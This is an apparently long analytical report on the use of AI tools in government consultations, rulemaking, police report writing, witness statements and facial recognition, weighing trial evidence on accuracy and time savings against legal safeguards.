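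The best evidence comes from the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which covers a different tool. In its blind test, the people coding the responses never saw the AI's output. The tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found. When it assigned human-written themes to responses, its F1 score was 0.75. In live pilots, where reviewers started from the tool's answers, the score was 0.93. The pilots used different responses, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from reviewers deferring to the tool.

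The same evaluation makes a fair comparison between the tool and people. On all eight questions coded by trained crowd workers, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. On the one question where two professional researchers independently coded the same 50 responses, the researchers did better, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 against 0.60 for the tool. Fifty responses are too few to be conclusive, but a department that employs trained researchers should not assume the tool matches them.

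### How much time the tools save

In the Scottish trial, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check each response, and one said Consult had saved "a heck of a lot of time". That is plausible, but nobody timed a team doing the same work without Consult. Editing the themes took far longer than the policy experts expected, and the evaluation concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations. The experts later decided they had changed the original themes too much.

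The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the whole cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. The estimate uses some rough cost figures and assumes that people would otherwise have analysed every response, although departments sometimes read only a sample in very large consultations. The UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that early tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods, but this figure covers only the analysis. Officials must still write the questions, check the themes and draft the government's response, and these tasks cost the same as before.

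Consult is still a pilot, which the UK government says has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. When it published the Scottish results, it promised that officials would always review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses. That promise may be hard to keep, because the Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response and the Department for Transport already treats formal checks of its own tool's sorting as optional.

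### Searching for rare objections

Consult was weakest at identifying points that were not on its list of themes. In the Scottish trial, it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", Consult had recorded that the respondent gave no reason. Some of these changes did not correct errors by Consult, since reviewers also used the label for generally negative answers or when they had overlooked a suitable theme. But some responses contained new arguments that a summary based on Consult's labels would have left out.

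Suppose the ministry holds a further consultation on its jewellery rule and receives 2,000 responses. Twenty of them, or 1%, come from charity shops which explain that people leave donations on the doorstep, so there is no seller to identify. The AI summary omits this. An official checks the summary by reading 100 responses chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of not coming from one of those shops, so the chance that none of the hundred does is

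0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The official therefore has about a 37% chance of never seeing the objection. The exact figure is closer to 36% because she doesn't read any response twice. The table gives exact figures for other samples from the same 2,000 responses.

| People who raise the objection | Chance of missing it in 100 responses | In 300 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 0.5% | Almost none | Almost none |
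| 20 (1%) | 36% | 4% | Almost none |
| 5 (0.25%) | 77% | 44% | 3% |
| 1 (0.05%) | 95% | 85% | 50% |

The Department for Transport gives its reviewers a calculator for choosing a sample size. For 5,000 responses with 15 themes, it recommends reading 120, but it assumes that at least 5% of respondents raise each theme. A sample of 120 would miss a theme raised by 1% of respondents about 30% of the time. The disability benefits evaluation has the same limitation, because it left themes below 5% out of its ranking test.

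To its credit, the Department for Transport also has its tool search separately for "golden insights", rare themes that matter to policy. According to the evaluation, the tool found 90% of them. But the reviewers who supplied the right answers had read only a sample of the larger consultations, so they would have missed many of the same rare points, and the true figure is probably lower.

For 2,000 responses, the ministry should simply read them all. At a minute each, this takes 33 hours, which is a small cost for a rule that will bind thousands of businesses. If there are 100,000 responses, reading them takes nearly 1,700 hours and the ministry will need a targeted search. It could have the model go through the responses one by one and list every objection and requested exception, with the exact words, before anyone draws up a list of themes. Officials should then read:

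- every response labelled "other" or "no reason given"
- every response from an organisation that the rule would regulate
- every response claiming that the rule is unlawful, dangerous or impossible to follow.

The ministry also needs to test how well this search works. It can add invented objections, each made only once and in ordinary language, to a test copy of the responses and count how many the search finds. If the search finds eight in ten, it has roughly a 20% chance of missing a real objection made by one person. It is much less likely to miss an objection made by 20 people, unless the model makes the same error each time. Random samples are still useful for estimating how often the tool mislabels common themes.

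### Comparing options

Counting who supports each option is an unreliable way to choose between them, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and a campaign can produce thousands of similar responses. In its internal guidance, the Department for Transport therefore prefers "a dominant view was" to "47% of respondents felt". An objection can be correct even if few people raise it. Jewellers would outnumber charity shops, for example, but the charity shops would still be right that nobody can record an unknown donor's name.

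An agent can also set out each option's costs and benefits, but its estimates depend on its assumptions. Suppose it assumes that recording a seller takes five minutes, and that dealers make six million purchases a year above £50 and one million above £200. Dealers would spend 500,000 hours a year recording sellers under a £50 threshold and about 83,000 under a £200 threshold. If recording a seller takes only two minutes, the difference falls from about 417,000 hours to 167,000. An official should be able to see and change the time estimate. She should also list the options herself first, including doing nothing, because the comparison won't cover any that the agent leaves out.

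### Drafting with Gemini and the Emirates' plan

In December 2025, officials at the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. ProPublica reports that the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, who said "We want good enough", later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

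The documented results are much more limited. In the demonstration, the presenter typed in a topic and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it appeared to lack the actual text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Another person briefed on the work told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort.

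A quick first draft could still be useful to an experienced rule writer, but the time it saves depends on how long she needs to find its mistakes. The department had lost more than 100 lawyers since the start of 2025. If it drafts more rules with fewer people to check them, each rule will get less attention, including some that keep gas pipelines from exploding.

In April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a more ambitious project, a Regulatory Intelligence Office that is to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government forecasts that this will make lawmaking up to 70% faster, but speed alone would not show that the laws were good. A useful evaluation would count how many of the system's suggested amendments officials rejected, and how many of the accepted ones later needed correction.

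### Checking rules against existing law

Before a rule takes effect, someone has to check that the statute authorises it and that it doesn't contradict other rules. An agent can compare definitions across hundreds of documents and find cross-references to repealed sections. It is harder to determine whether a regulation exceeds the powers in its statute, and the US government has used AI for this at scale.

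The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led until May 2025, developed a tool for selecting regulations to repeal. *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, by midian182, summarises a Washington Post report on the plan to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them. The housing department, HUD, tried the tool first and made decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day.

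Documents released later describe SweetREX, apparently the same tool or a version of it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* notes that its creator was a third-year economics undergraduate. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), the tool's criteria for eliminating rules included imposing costs on private companies and limiting innovation. Nearly every safety rule costs a company something, so whoever sets a criterion that considers only costs makes a policy choice before the model processes any regulations.

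HUD said the tool was not meant to replace its staff's judgement, and staff could mark where they disagreed. But FedScoop reports that the presentation to HUD treated elimination as "the default case". An official who wanted to keep a rule therefore had to object, or the recommendation to eliminate it would stand. A safer form would have no default and would require a written reason for keeping or eliminating a rule.

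According to the Daily Beast, a HUD employee told the Post that the tool made several errors, including in judging whether regulatory language went beyond the statute. HUD would not disclose how many regulations it was examining. Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate without knowing how many recommendations staff reversed, and the count of 1,083 decisions shows only that the process was fast.

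The tool can also process more than 100,000 public comments in under half an hour, according to its documents. People would need about 530 hours to check the results for 100,000 comments, even at 19 seconds each, the median time reviewers took in the disability benefits trial.

### What US law asks of the official who signs

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency making a rule must normally publish its proposal, let the public comment, consider the relevant material it receives and explain the rule's basis and purpose. Repealing a rule counts as making one, so the same duties apply. Courts also require the agency to respond to significant comments, which are those that raise a relevant point that could, if correct, require a change to the proposal. The number of people who raise the point does not matter, so ranking themes by frequency can't identify which comments need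 a response.

The agency must also explain how the facts it found support its choice. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Department of Transportation's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars. The department had concluded that the automatic belts might not work, but never considered requiring airbags alone. An AI tool that checks each rule only for reasons to remove it could easily repeat this mistake.

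Agencies publish their reasons for a rule and their answers to comments in the preamble, which is printed before the rule's text. Judges rely on the preamble to decide whether the rule is lawful, and they generally consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not better ones its lawyers think of during the lawsuit. One employee recalled that the presenter at the Gemini demonstration dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad".

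The Administrative Procedure Act lets US agencies skip public comment for "good cause", and in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use this exception to repeal regulations they found unlawful. If officials trusted an AI tool that wrongly classified a rule as going beyond what its statute allows, they could repeal the rule without hearing from the people who would have pointed out the error.

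The Act does not forbid an agency to use AI to sort comments or draft answers to them, and it does not require the official who signs the rule to read every comment. The harder problem, as with AI-drafted judgments, is that the model can produce plausible reasons for dismissing an objection that should have changed the rule. Courts rarely question officials about how they reached a decision, so a judge may never learn that nobody at the agency considered the objection.

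An agency can guard against this by having a named official write a sentence or two on each significant comment, saying whether the rule will change and why, before the agent turns these notes into a preamble. In the jewellery case, the official would have to explain in writing why charity shops should record a seller for donated items, which have none, and would probably change "acquires" to "buys".

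## Drafting police reports and witness statements

A police report can help keep someone in jail the day after an officer writes it. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report is often the only official record of what happened. In the United States, a judge may read little else before deciding whether the police had *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. The report also affects whether the suspect stays in custody until trial and what plea bargain the prosecutor offers. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in many cases nobody questions the officer in court about the report, and a false statement in it can help convict someone without ever being tested.

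### From body camera to draft

Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, announced its report-writing tool, Draft One, in April 2024. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and the officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether she made an arrest. Draft One sends all this to a language model with Axon's instructions for writing a report. The draft usually gives the background, the officer's actions, the suspect's reactions and the basis for suspicion or probable cause. It can also contain blanks for her to fill in and deliberate mistakes for her to find. She edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and puts it into the department's records system.

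Probable cause is the most delicate part of a police report. The officer had some reason for the arrest when she made it, but the model writes the reason afterwards, from a transcript. If she never said her reason aloud, the model may supply a different one that sounds just as good. The same problem arises when a judge enters only "guilty" and asks the model for reasons.

A transcript also leaves out what people see or do but don't mention. In the burglary case, suppose the officer notices fresh mud on the kitchen windowsill and a bruise on the householder's wrist. If nobody mentions them, the model can't put them in the report. If he shows her a photograph of a man and asks whether she has seen him before, and she nods, the transcript includes his question but not her answer.

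Officers can partly fix this by describing their actions and observations aloud. The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, trained its officers to do this before the trial, because earlier tests had shown that it made the drafts more accurate. But if an officer says "I can smell alcohol", the draft will probably give the smell as a fact, although the recording shows only that he said so.

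The transcription can go wrong too. A white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) cites studies in which speech recognition performed much worse on African American Vernacular English. Transcripts can also include other voices. In Heber City, Utah, Draft One picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, an error that the officer editing the report noticed (Sims, *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog*).

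### The promise of saved time

Vendors and police leaders defend these tools mainly by claiming that they save time. Axon's announcement quoted an officer from a department testing Draft One, who said that users spent 82% less time on reports. Axon's Rick Smith, quoted in Futurism, calculated more modestly that if officers spend half their day on reports and the software halves that, it frees a quarter of their time. An officer in Heber City said that a rival tool, Code Four, saved him six to eight hours a week.

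Many American police departments are short of officers, and Ann O'Brien, the councilwoman who pushed for a trial of the software in Phoenix, argues that officers can't answer calls while they are doing paperwork (ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026)). If the software did free a quarter of each officer's day, a city with 100 patrol officers would gain the equivalent of 25 more.

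### The Manchester trial

Adams and colleagues tested the claim in a randomised trial with the Manchester police in 2024. Of the 85 patrol officers who volunteered, the researchers randomly assigned 42 to use Draft One after a 17-minute training video, while the other 43 wrote reports as usual. They used the records system to measure the time between an officer opening a new report and submitting it for review. They published their method in advance so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

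The trial produced 755 reports. Some officers write faster than others, so the researchers used a model that gives each officer a separate baseline:

minutes = γ₀ + γ₁ · AI + officer effect + ε

Here γ₀ is the average time without Draft One, AI is 1 for officers who had the tool and 0 for the rest, and ε is the variation among one officer's reports. γ₁ is the effect of the tool, so a negative value means it saves time. The 95% ranges in the table follow from the published standard errors.

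| Reports included | Number | Average without AI | Effect of AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 111 min | −30 min | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 717 | 47 min | +3 min | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 732 | 51 min | +2 min | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 496 | 30 min | +0.4 min | −3 to +4 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The top row, which was the planned analysis, is weak evidence because a few extremely long reports make the estimate so imprecise that it is compatible with a saving of more than an hour and a half. The other rows are much more precise and are compatible with a saving of at most a few minutes. However, excluding reports because they took a long time can distort the comparison. The researchers therefore also analysed the logarithm of the time, which keeps all 755 reports but gives extreme ones less influence. The estimated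 saving was about 2%, with a range from a 20% saving to a 20% increase.

So the trial can't rule out a saving of 10%, but it is incompatible with 82% or Smith's figure of half. The researchers also used a full year of reports, 6,084 in all, to compare how each group's times changed once the trial began, and again found no significant effect.

Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Officers already reuse standard wording for common incidents, so they don't write those reports from scratch. Much of the work on a report is also data entry, with a separate record for every witness, suspect and piece of property, and Draft One doesn't do this. If the narrative takes 15 minutes of a 47-minute report, cutting that time by 82% would save about 12 minutes, some of which the officer must then spend checking the draft.

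Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and the deputy chief explained that reviewing the drafts had cut into the time saved by generating them, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

Adams urged caution, telling KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that the study had measured one outcome in one department, and only once. The trial was also disrupted by events including the arrival of new shift commanders at the start and a police shooting in the last week. It measured only the first submission, so a department could still save time later if supervisors sent fewer AI-assisted reports back for correction.

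### What officers believed and what reviewers found

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the officers after the trial. Of those who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time. Yet as a group they rated its usefulness and speed no higher than officers who had never used it, which suggests that many were reporting what they had expected. In Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast funded by the US Department of Justice, Adams blames confirmation bias and says the data show these officers are wrong. That slightly overstates the finding, because an average effect of zero is compatible with some officers saving time and others losing it. But a police chief can't justify a contract with a survey in which about half the users said the tool saved them time.

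The supervisors in Manchester also thought reports had become better and more complete, but they may have been judging the idea of the tool as much as the reports. In a later, triple-blind experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 92 reviewers 80 reports from a randomised trial. The reviewers were all sergeants or above, had approved reports for an average of nearly 22 years, and did not know which reports used AI. According to the ACLU, 20 of the 80 used AI, and all 20 were written with Draft One.

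The reviewers found no overall difference in quality, but rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). The effect would move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. All six of the separate ratings were lower for AI. If the tool made no difference and the ratings were independent, all six would point the same way with a probability of only

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.031

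The ratings are probably not independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything. Even six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one p < 0.05 by luck. Reviewers also rated accuracy by impression rather than by counting errors against the footage. The result is therefore moderate evidence that the AI-assisted reports were less accurate, and it does not support the claim that they were better.

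The reviewers' decisions are more worrying than their ratings. They noticed that the AI-assisted reports were less complete, but approved about 22% of the reports in each group, roughly the share that supervisors approve at the first attempt in ordinary work. They also couldn't tell which reports used AI. Given one of each, they would have identified the AI-assisted one half the time, no better than chance. The ACLU finds the ratings reassuring, arguing that experienced managers are not fooled by authoritative prose. But a low accuracy rating doesn't protect a suspect if the supervisor still approves the report.

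Axon's own research is more favourable. Axon (2024) describes a double-blind study in which Draft One improved terminology and coherence and did about as well as officers on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. It also reports that its bias studies did not detect a significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. This does not show that no difference exists, since a small study can easily miss one.

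### Would a newer model do better?

The Manchester officers used a version of Draft One built on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Current models are far more capable and would probably produce more readable reports with fewer invented details. The trial therefore doesn't measure the performance of a 2026 product that a department might be considering.

But some of the causes have little to do with the model. A better model still can't report a bruise that nobody mentioned, and the officer still has to enter the property records and check the draft. Tools that also analyse the video, as Code Four does, could supply some of what the audio leaves out. They also add a new kind of error, because the software has to interpret what it detects, such as whether a man reaching into his jacket is going for a weapon or his driving licence.

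Newer trials have not settled the matter yet. The Phoenix pilot runs until the end of December 2026. Canada's national police, the RCMP, began testing Draft One in July in ten detachments in Alberta and British Columbia and is still evaluating it, according to Western Standard's *RCMP testing AI-drafted reports taken from body cam audio*. Police officers in Lafayette complained about a newer Axon tool, and the company replied that the officers had early access to an unfinished product (Techdirt). Both sides may be right, but their exchange does little to help buyers judge the tool.

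### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

An officer's report contains the officer's account. In England and Wales, a victim's account goes into a separate witness statement, on a form called the MG11. The statement should be in the victim's own words and include any swear words the attacker used.

Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a tool called ADA that drafts witness statements in domestic abuse cases. An officer interviews the victim by video call, and software transcribes the audio. ADA then takes two or three minutes to turn the transcript into a statement. The officer corrects it, and the victim reads it and signs it electronically. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) assessed the first version for the Open University in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*.

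One study compared 14 AI-written statements with eight written by officers. The AI statements had fewer than half as many grammatical errors (3.9 per statement against 8.8) but were harder to read, scoring 53 on a standard readability scale where 60 to 70 is plain English. The officers' statements scored 63. Software for classifying writing styles also labelled the AI statements "academic prose" six times as often as the officers'.

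This is a legal problem as well as a matter of taste. One statement contained the word "insidious", which the officer knew the victim had not used. Even if the word fits what she meant, the defence can ask her about it in court, and she may look unreliable if she can't explain her own statement. Early drafts also had asterisks in place of swear words and included words nobody had spoken, such as the name of Akhilesh Yadav, an Indian politician. The developers quickly fixed these faults, but some of the fixes caused new ones.

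ADA also failed to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones. If a victim mentioned her new partner in passing, he appeared in the statement, though he had nothing to do with the offence. In complicated cases, its statements jumped back and forth in time, and one officer found that fixing such a statement took longer than writing one.

Officers valued being able to look at the victim instead of typing, and one officer who usually took three or four pages of notes needed less than a page. An officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings and a better rapport with victims. The tool may well be worth having for that officer even if the average officer gains nothing.

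But taking notes during an interview also helps an officer think. One interviewee said that while writing a statement he notices what is missing and asks about it. ADA produces its draft only after the interview, so an officer who notices a gap then may have to call the victim back. The interviewees agreed that only experienced officers should use it, and one would exclude anyone with less than two years' service. A force that follows this advice still has to make sure that its new officers write enough statements to become experienced.

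There is little evidence on whether AI saves officers time. The ACLU quotes a summary by Adams in which the Hertfordshire result was 18.5 minutes *more* per incident with AI. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird warn that there were too few cases to draw firm conclusions about writing time, and conclude only that extra checking cancelled some of the gains. Much larger savings seem to come from the video call. A call takes an average of 43 minutes of an officer's time, compared with four hours and 18 minutes for a visit, though this is partly because officers visit the more urgent cases. A force that introduces AI and video calls together could easily credit the AI with time that the calls saved.

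Other forces have bought similar tools. The compliance firm VinciWorks cites reports that Police.AI, the national centre for AI in policing, told some forces in England and Wales to stop using software that turns interviews into court statements until they had properly assessed it.

### Memory and authorship

According to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*, the ACLU argues that officers should record what they remember before an AI-written story contaminates their memory. Better software would not remove this objection. Suppose an officer remembers that a man stepped back and then raised his arm, but the AI draft, based on shouting in the audio, describes the man as raising his arm and "advancing". The officer isn't certain and the sentence reads well, so he leaves it in. A year later, he may sincerely remember the man advancing.

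Writing about an event also helps the writer remember it. Adams, who used to be a police officer, says that when former colleagues ask him about incidents he attended, he can't recall the ones he never wrote about. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who appears with him on Just Science, fears that an officer under cross-examination will one day answer, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it". Both men rely mostly on experience and on general research into writing and recall, so the size of the effect in police work is unclear.

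The ACLU also warns that seeing the AI draft first could help a dishonest officer lie, because it shows him what the microphone picked up. If he hit someone out of view and the draft doesn't mention it, he knows he can leave it out. An officer who has to write his own account first takes a greater risk by lying, because the recording may contradict him.

Police leaders reply that the officer remains the author. Fresno's police department limited its pilot to misdemeanours, and its deputy chief, Rob Beckwith, called the draft "nothing more than a template". Officers must edit it and attest that it matches their recollection. Supporters can also point out that officers did not write reports from memory alone before AI. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that many reports were already boilerplate with new names and dates, and many American departments let officers watch their footage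 before writing.

This reply is convincing for a report on a stolen bicycle, but much less so for one on a disputed use of force, where the case depends on what the officer perceived. An attestation makes the officer answerable for the text, but it can't separate his memory from a draft he has already read. Attestations also become less reliable as officers get used to the drafts. At a police chiefs' conference in 2026, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts chiefs, described officers who check the first few drafts closely but stop reading carefully after dozens of good ones (Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026)).

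He also cited a federal case in Chicago about immigration enforcement. Judge Sara Ellis questioned the credibility of agents after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a use-of-force report. She also found discrepancies between official accounts and the video. An appeals court later vacated her injunction because the dispute had become moot, so the case set no rule about AI-written reports.

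As a compromise, Adams proposes using AI only in the middle of the work. The officer begins with notes or a dictated account, the model puts them in order, and the officer then reviews every sentence. After the burglary, the officer could spend two minutes in his car describing the forced door, the mud and the bruise before he opens any draft. This would use up some of the time the tool is meant to save, but that seems a minor drawback because the Manchester trial found no time savings.

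### Disclosure in Arizona, Utah and California

Truleo, another report-writing product, comes closer to this approach. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird describe it as software that turns an officer's voicemail into a report. In November 2026, an Arizona court considered a report written with Truleo.

A state trooper stopped Anthony Quidera's car on a motorway near Phoenix after recording its speed at more than 100 mph. He reported a smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes, open containers and six out of six signs of intoxication in an eye test. At the end of the report, he disclosed that he had used the AI tool Truleo and that all facts came solely from "the officer's account". Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel could not tell how much of the narrative AI had written, and the original account was not attached. He released Quidera because he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time" (ABC15's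 *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026)). Prosecutors could still pursue the case, and Quidera was due in court again that month.

According to Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, the state police replied that the trooper remains the author, must check the draft against the camera footage and needs a supervisor's approval. These are good rules, but Fenzel could not check whether anyone had followed them. If the trooper had dictated an account, attaching it would have answered most of his question.

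Later that month, Fenzel dealt with an arrest in Gilbert in which the officer had used Draft One. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight because he didn't know how much AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge because the report did not show that the alleged victim feared imminent injury. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns, so it is too early to call this a trend.

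ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* prints a disclosure that the county's prosecutors drafted for officers to use. In it, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. An officer who typed his own account and had a model tidy it could sign this honestly, but one who used Draft One hardly could, because the model composed the narrative from a transcript. Draft One is one of the most prominent products, so using this as a standard disclosure will create the credibility problem it was meant to prevent.

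Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* describes how states have begun to respond. Utah passed Senate Bill 180 in 2025, and California's Senate Bill 524 took effect in January 2026.

| Requirement | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Tell readers that AI helped write the report | Yes | Yes |
| Officer's confirmation | Has reviewed the report for accuracy | Has reviewed it, and the facts are true |
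| Keep the first AI draft | Not required | For as long as the final report |
| Record how the officer used AI | Not required | Who used it, and which footage |

A disclosure like Utah's would not have helped Fenzel, because a judge learns from it only that AI was involved, not how much. Under California's rules, a defence lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report to see which sentences came from the model and what the officer changed. As EFF described Draft One, the draft disappears when the officer closes the window, and nobody can later separate the officer's words from the software's. A California department has to make sure that a copy of the first draft is kept.

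Police may object that a saved draft gives the defence trivial differences to exploit. California has partly addressed this by providing that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. A draft can also protect an honest officer by showing that she corrected the software's mistakes. But if the final report is identical to the draft, the match doesn't show whether she checked every line and found nothing wrong or read none of it. The draft also doesn't record what she remembered before seeing it, so a department should keep her own notes or dictation as well.

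Both laws depend on officers admitting that they used AI. Experienced supervisors could not detect AI use in the blind experiment, and a judge probably can't either. Quidera's trooper was open about using it and lost the hearing, while a colleague who secretly used a public chatbot would have avoided that problem. Courts that want honest disclosure should therefore ask for the missing record before they discount the evidence.

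### How an officer caught a false threat

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts an error that ABC News Australia reported in October 2026. According to a Draft One report about someone with a hidden firearm, the person had "previously made threats against" a woman's life, but the woman said on the body-camera footage that there were "no threats or anything like that". An officer found the mistake while testing the tool on a past case, so the draft harmed nobody.

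In a live case, that sentence could have led to a more serious charge or a refusal of bail. Anyone reading the draft would notice the frog, but readers expect threats in a report about a hidden gun, which makes this error much more dangerous. The only way to catch it was to compare the draft with what the woman had said.

An officer can't check every word against the recording, because watching a 40-minute recording takes nearly as long as a typical Manchester report took to write. But she can pick out the sentences that could change a charge or a bail decision, such as those about threats, weapons, injuries and who did what. For each, she should find the moment in the recording and listen to it and what came just before and after, noting who is speaking and whether they are confirming or denying something. Checking ten such sentences at two minutes each takes 20 minutes.

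That procedure finds false statements but not omissions. If the draft had left out the woman's denial, every remaining sentence could have been true, but the suspect would have lost a fact in his favour. To find such gaps, the officer needs notes she wrote before reading the draft, and she should search the transcript for answers that help the suspect.

Software could speed up the work by linking each sentence of a draft to the seconds of audio it is based on. The officer would click on the sentence about threats and hear the woman say there had been none.

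## Finding leads and assessing intelligence

A lead is a reason to investigate someone. To arrest that person, police need facts that make it reasonable to suspect him of the crime or, in the United States, facts that meet the stricter test of probable cause. Police can follow a lead from an anonymous call or a computer match because a wrong lead usually wastes only their time.

A lead can come to look like grounds for arrest without anyone finding new evidence. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report from Diario Judicial, describes a case that began in August 2024, when a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the security video through a facial recognition system, which linked the face to a police mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer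 wrote in the criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools and that the two men matched. The complaint led to a warrant, police arrested Osorio in January 2025, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Each document made the case look stronger, but all of them apparently rested on a single match and the detective's agreement with it. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May because Osorio had been at work in Nebraska when the man went to the bank.

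### From probe image to arrest

A careful investigation that uses facial recognition has five steps.

1. An officer chooses a *probe image*, usually a frame from a security camera. If the face is blurred or in shadow, the software has less to compare.
2. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares it with every photograph in a database and lists the most similar people as *ranked candidates*, each with a score.
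3. A trained person compares the probe image with the candidates, and may reject them all.
4. Investigators look for *independent evidence*, which is evidence that doesn't depend on two faces looking alike, such as a payment record, a phone's location or stolen goods.
5. If they find enough, they arrest the suspect or ask a judge for a warrant.

AI agents can search more material than officers have time to. An officer who spent five seconds on each photograph would need nearly 1,400 hours to look through a million, and few crimes would justify that much time.

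A facial recognition score measures how similar two pictures are, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that they show the same person. That chance also depends on how many people are in the database and whether the offender is one of them.

### Ten false candidates in a million

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 faces, and the software wrongly matches an innocent person to the probe image once in every 100,000 comparisons. The expected number of false candidates is

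1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the offender is also in the database and the software finds him, there are 11 candidates, and one picked at random has about a 9% chance of being the offender. If he isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent. The search will still almost certainly return someone, because the chance of no false match in a million comparisons is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000.

Ranking the candidates helps, because the real offender will usually score highest if the picture is clear. But someone will score highest even when the offender is not in the database. Better software also helps. With one error per million comparisons, the search would produce one false candidate instead of ten, though a search of ten million faces would again produce ten.

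Independent evidence makes a much larger difference. Take a candidate with a 1 in 11 chance of being the offender, which means odds of 1 to 10. Suppose police find that his phone was near the scene, and that this would be true of 90% of offenders but only 0.1% of innocent candidates. The odds become

1/10 × 0.9/0.001 = 90

That is 90 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. Now suppose that police show a witness a photo line-up instead. She would pick out the real offender 60% of the time, but she would also pick out an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. The odds become

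1/10 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.15

The probability has risen only from 9% to 13%. The witness's identification adds little to the software's match, because the software chose this man for his resemblance to the offender. Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff makes the same argument. The other people in a line-up are fillers, so the software's candidate is likely to look more like the offender than they do.

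### Robert Williams and Detroit's rules

Gander Newsroom's *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* (2024) reports that facial recognition software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match to a man on security video of a 2018 theft from a Detroit watch shop. Police put his picture in a line-up, showed it to a witness and arrested him without carrying out the fourth step.

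In June 2024, the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to follow new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets them out:

- Police may not hold a line-up on the basis of a face match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
- A match plus a line-up identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document the independent evidence, and two supervisors must sign it off.
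- The line-up may not use the photograph that the search returned. The witness sees one picture at a time, must say how confident she is, and may not be told about the match.
- Investigators must record the quality of the probe image and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database but did not come up. If anyone is charged, the prosecutor receives these forms.

Requiring a count of the other photographs is useful because it can reveal evidence against a match that a ranked list of candidates does not show. If the database holds six pictures of a man and only one resembles the probe, the software has failed to match him five times, which is evidence that he is the wrong man.

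The rule about evidence probably matters more than the three sign-offs, because three people who look at the same match can all make the same mistake. Detroit police told Michigan Public that they had written a facial recognition policy with three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). Yet in 2023 the police chief announced further rules after a woman who was eight months pregnant said she had been wrongly charged with carjacking, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

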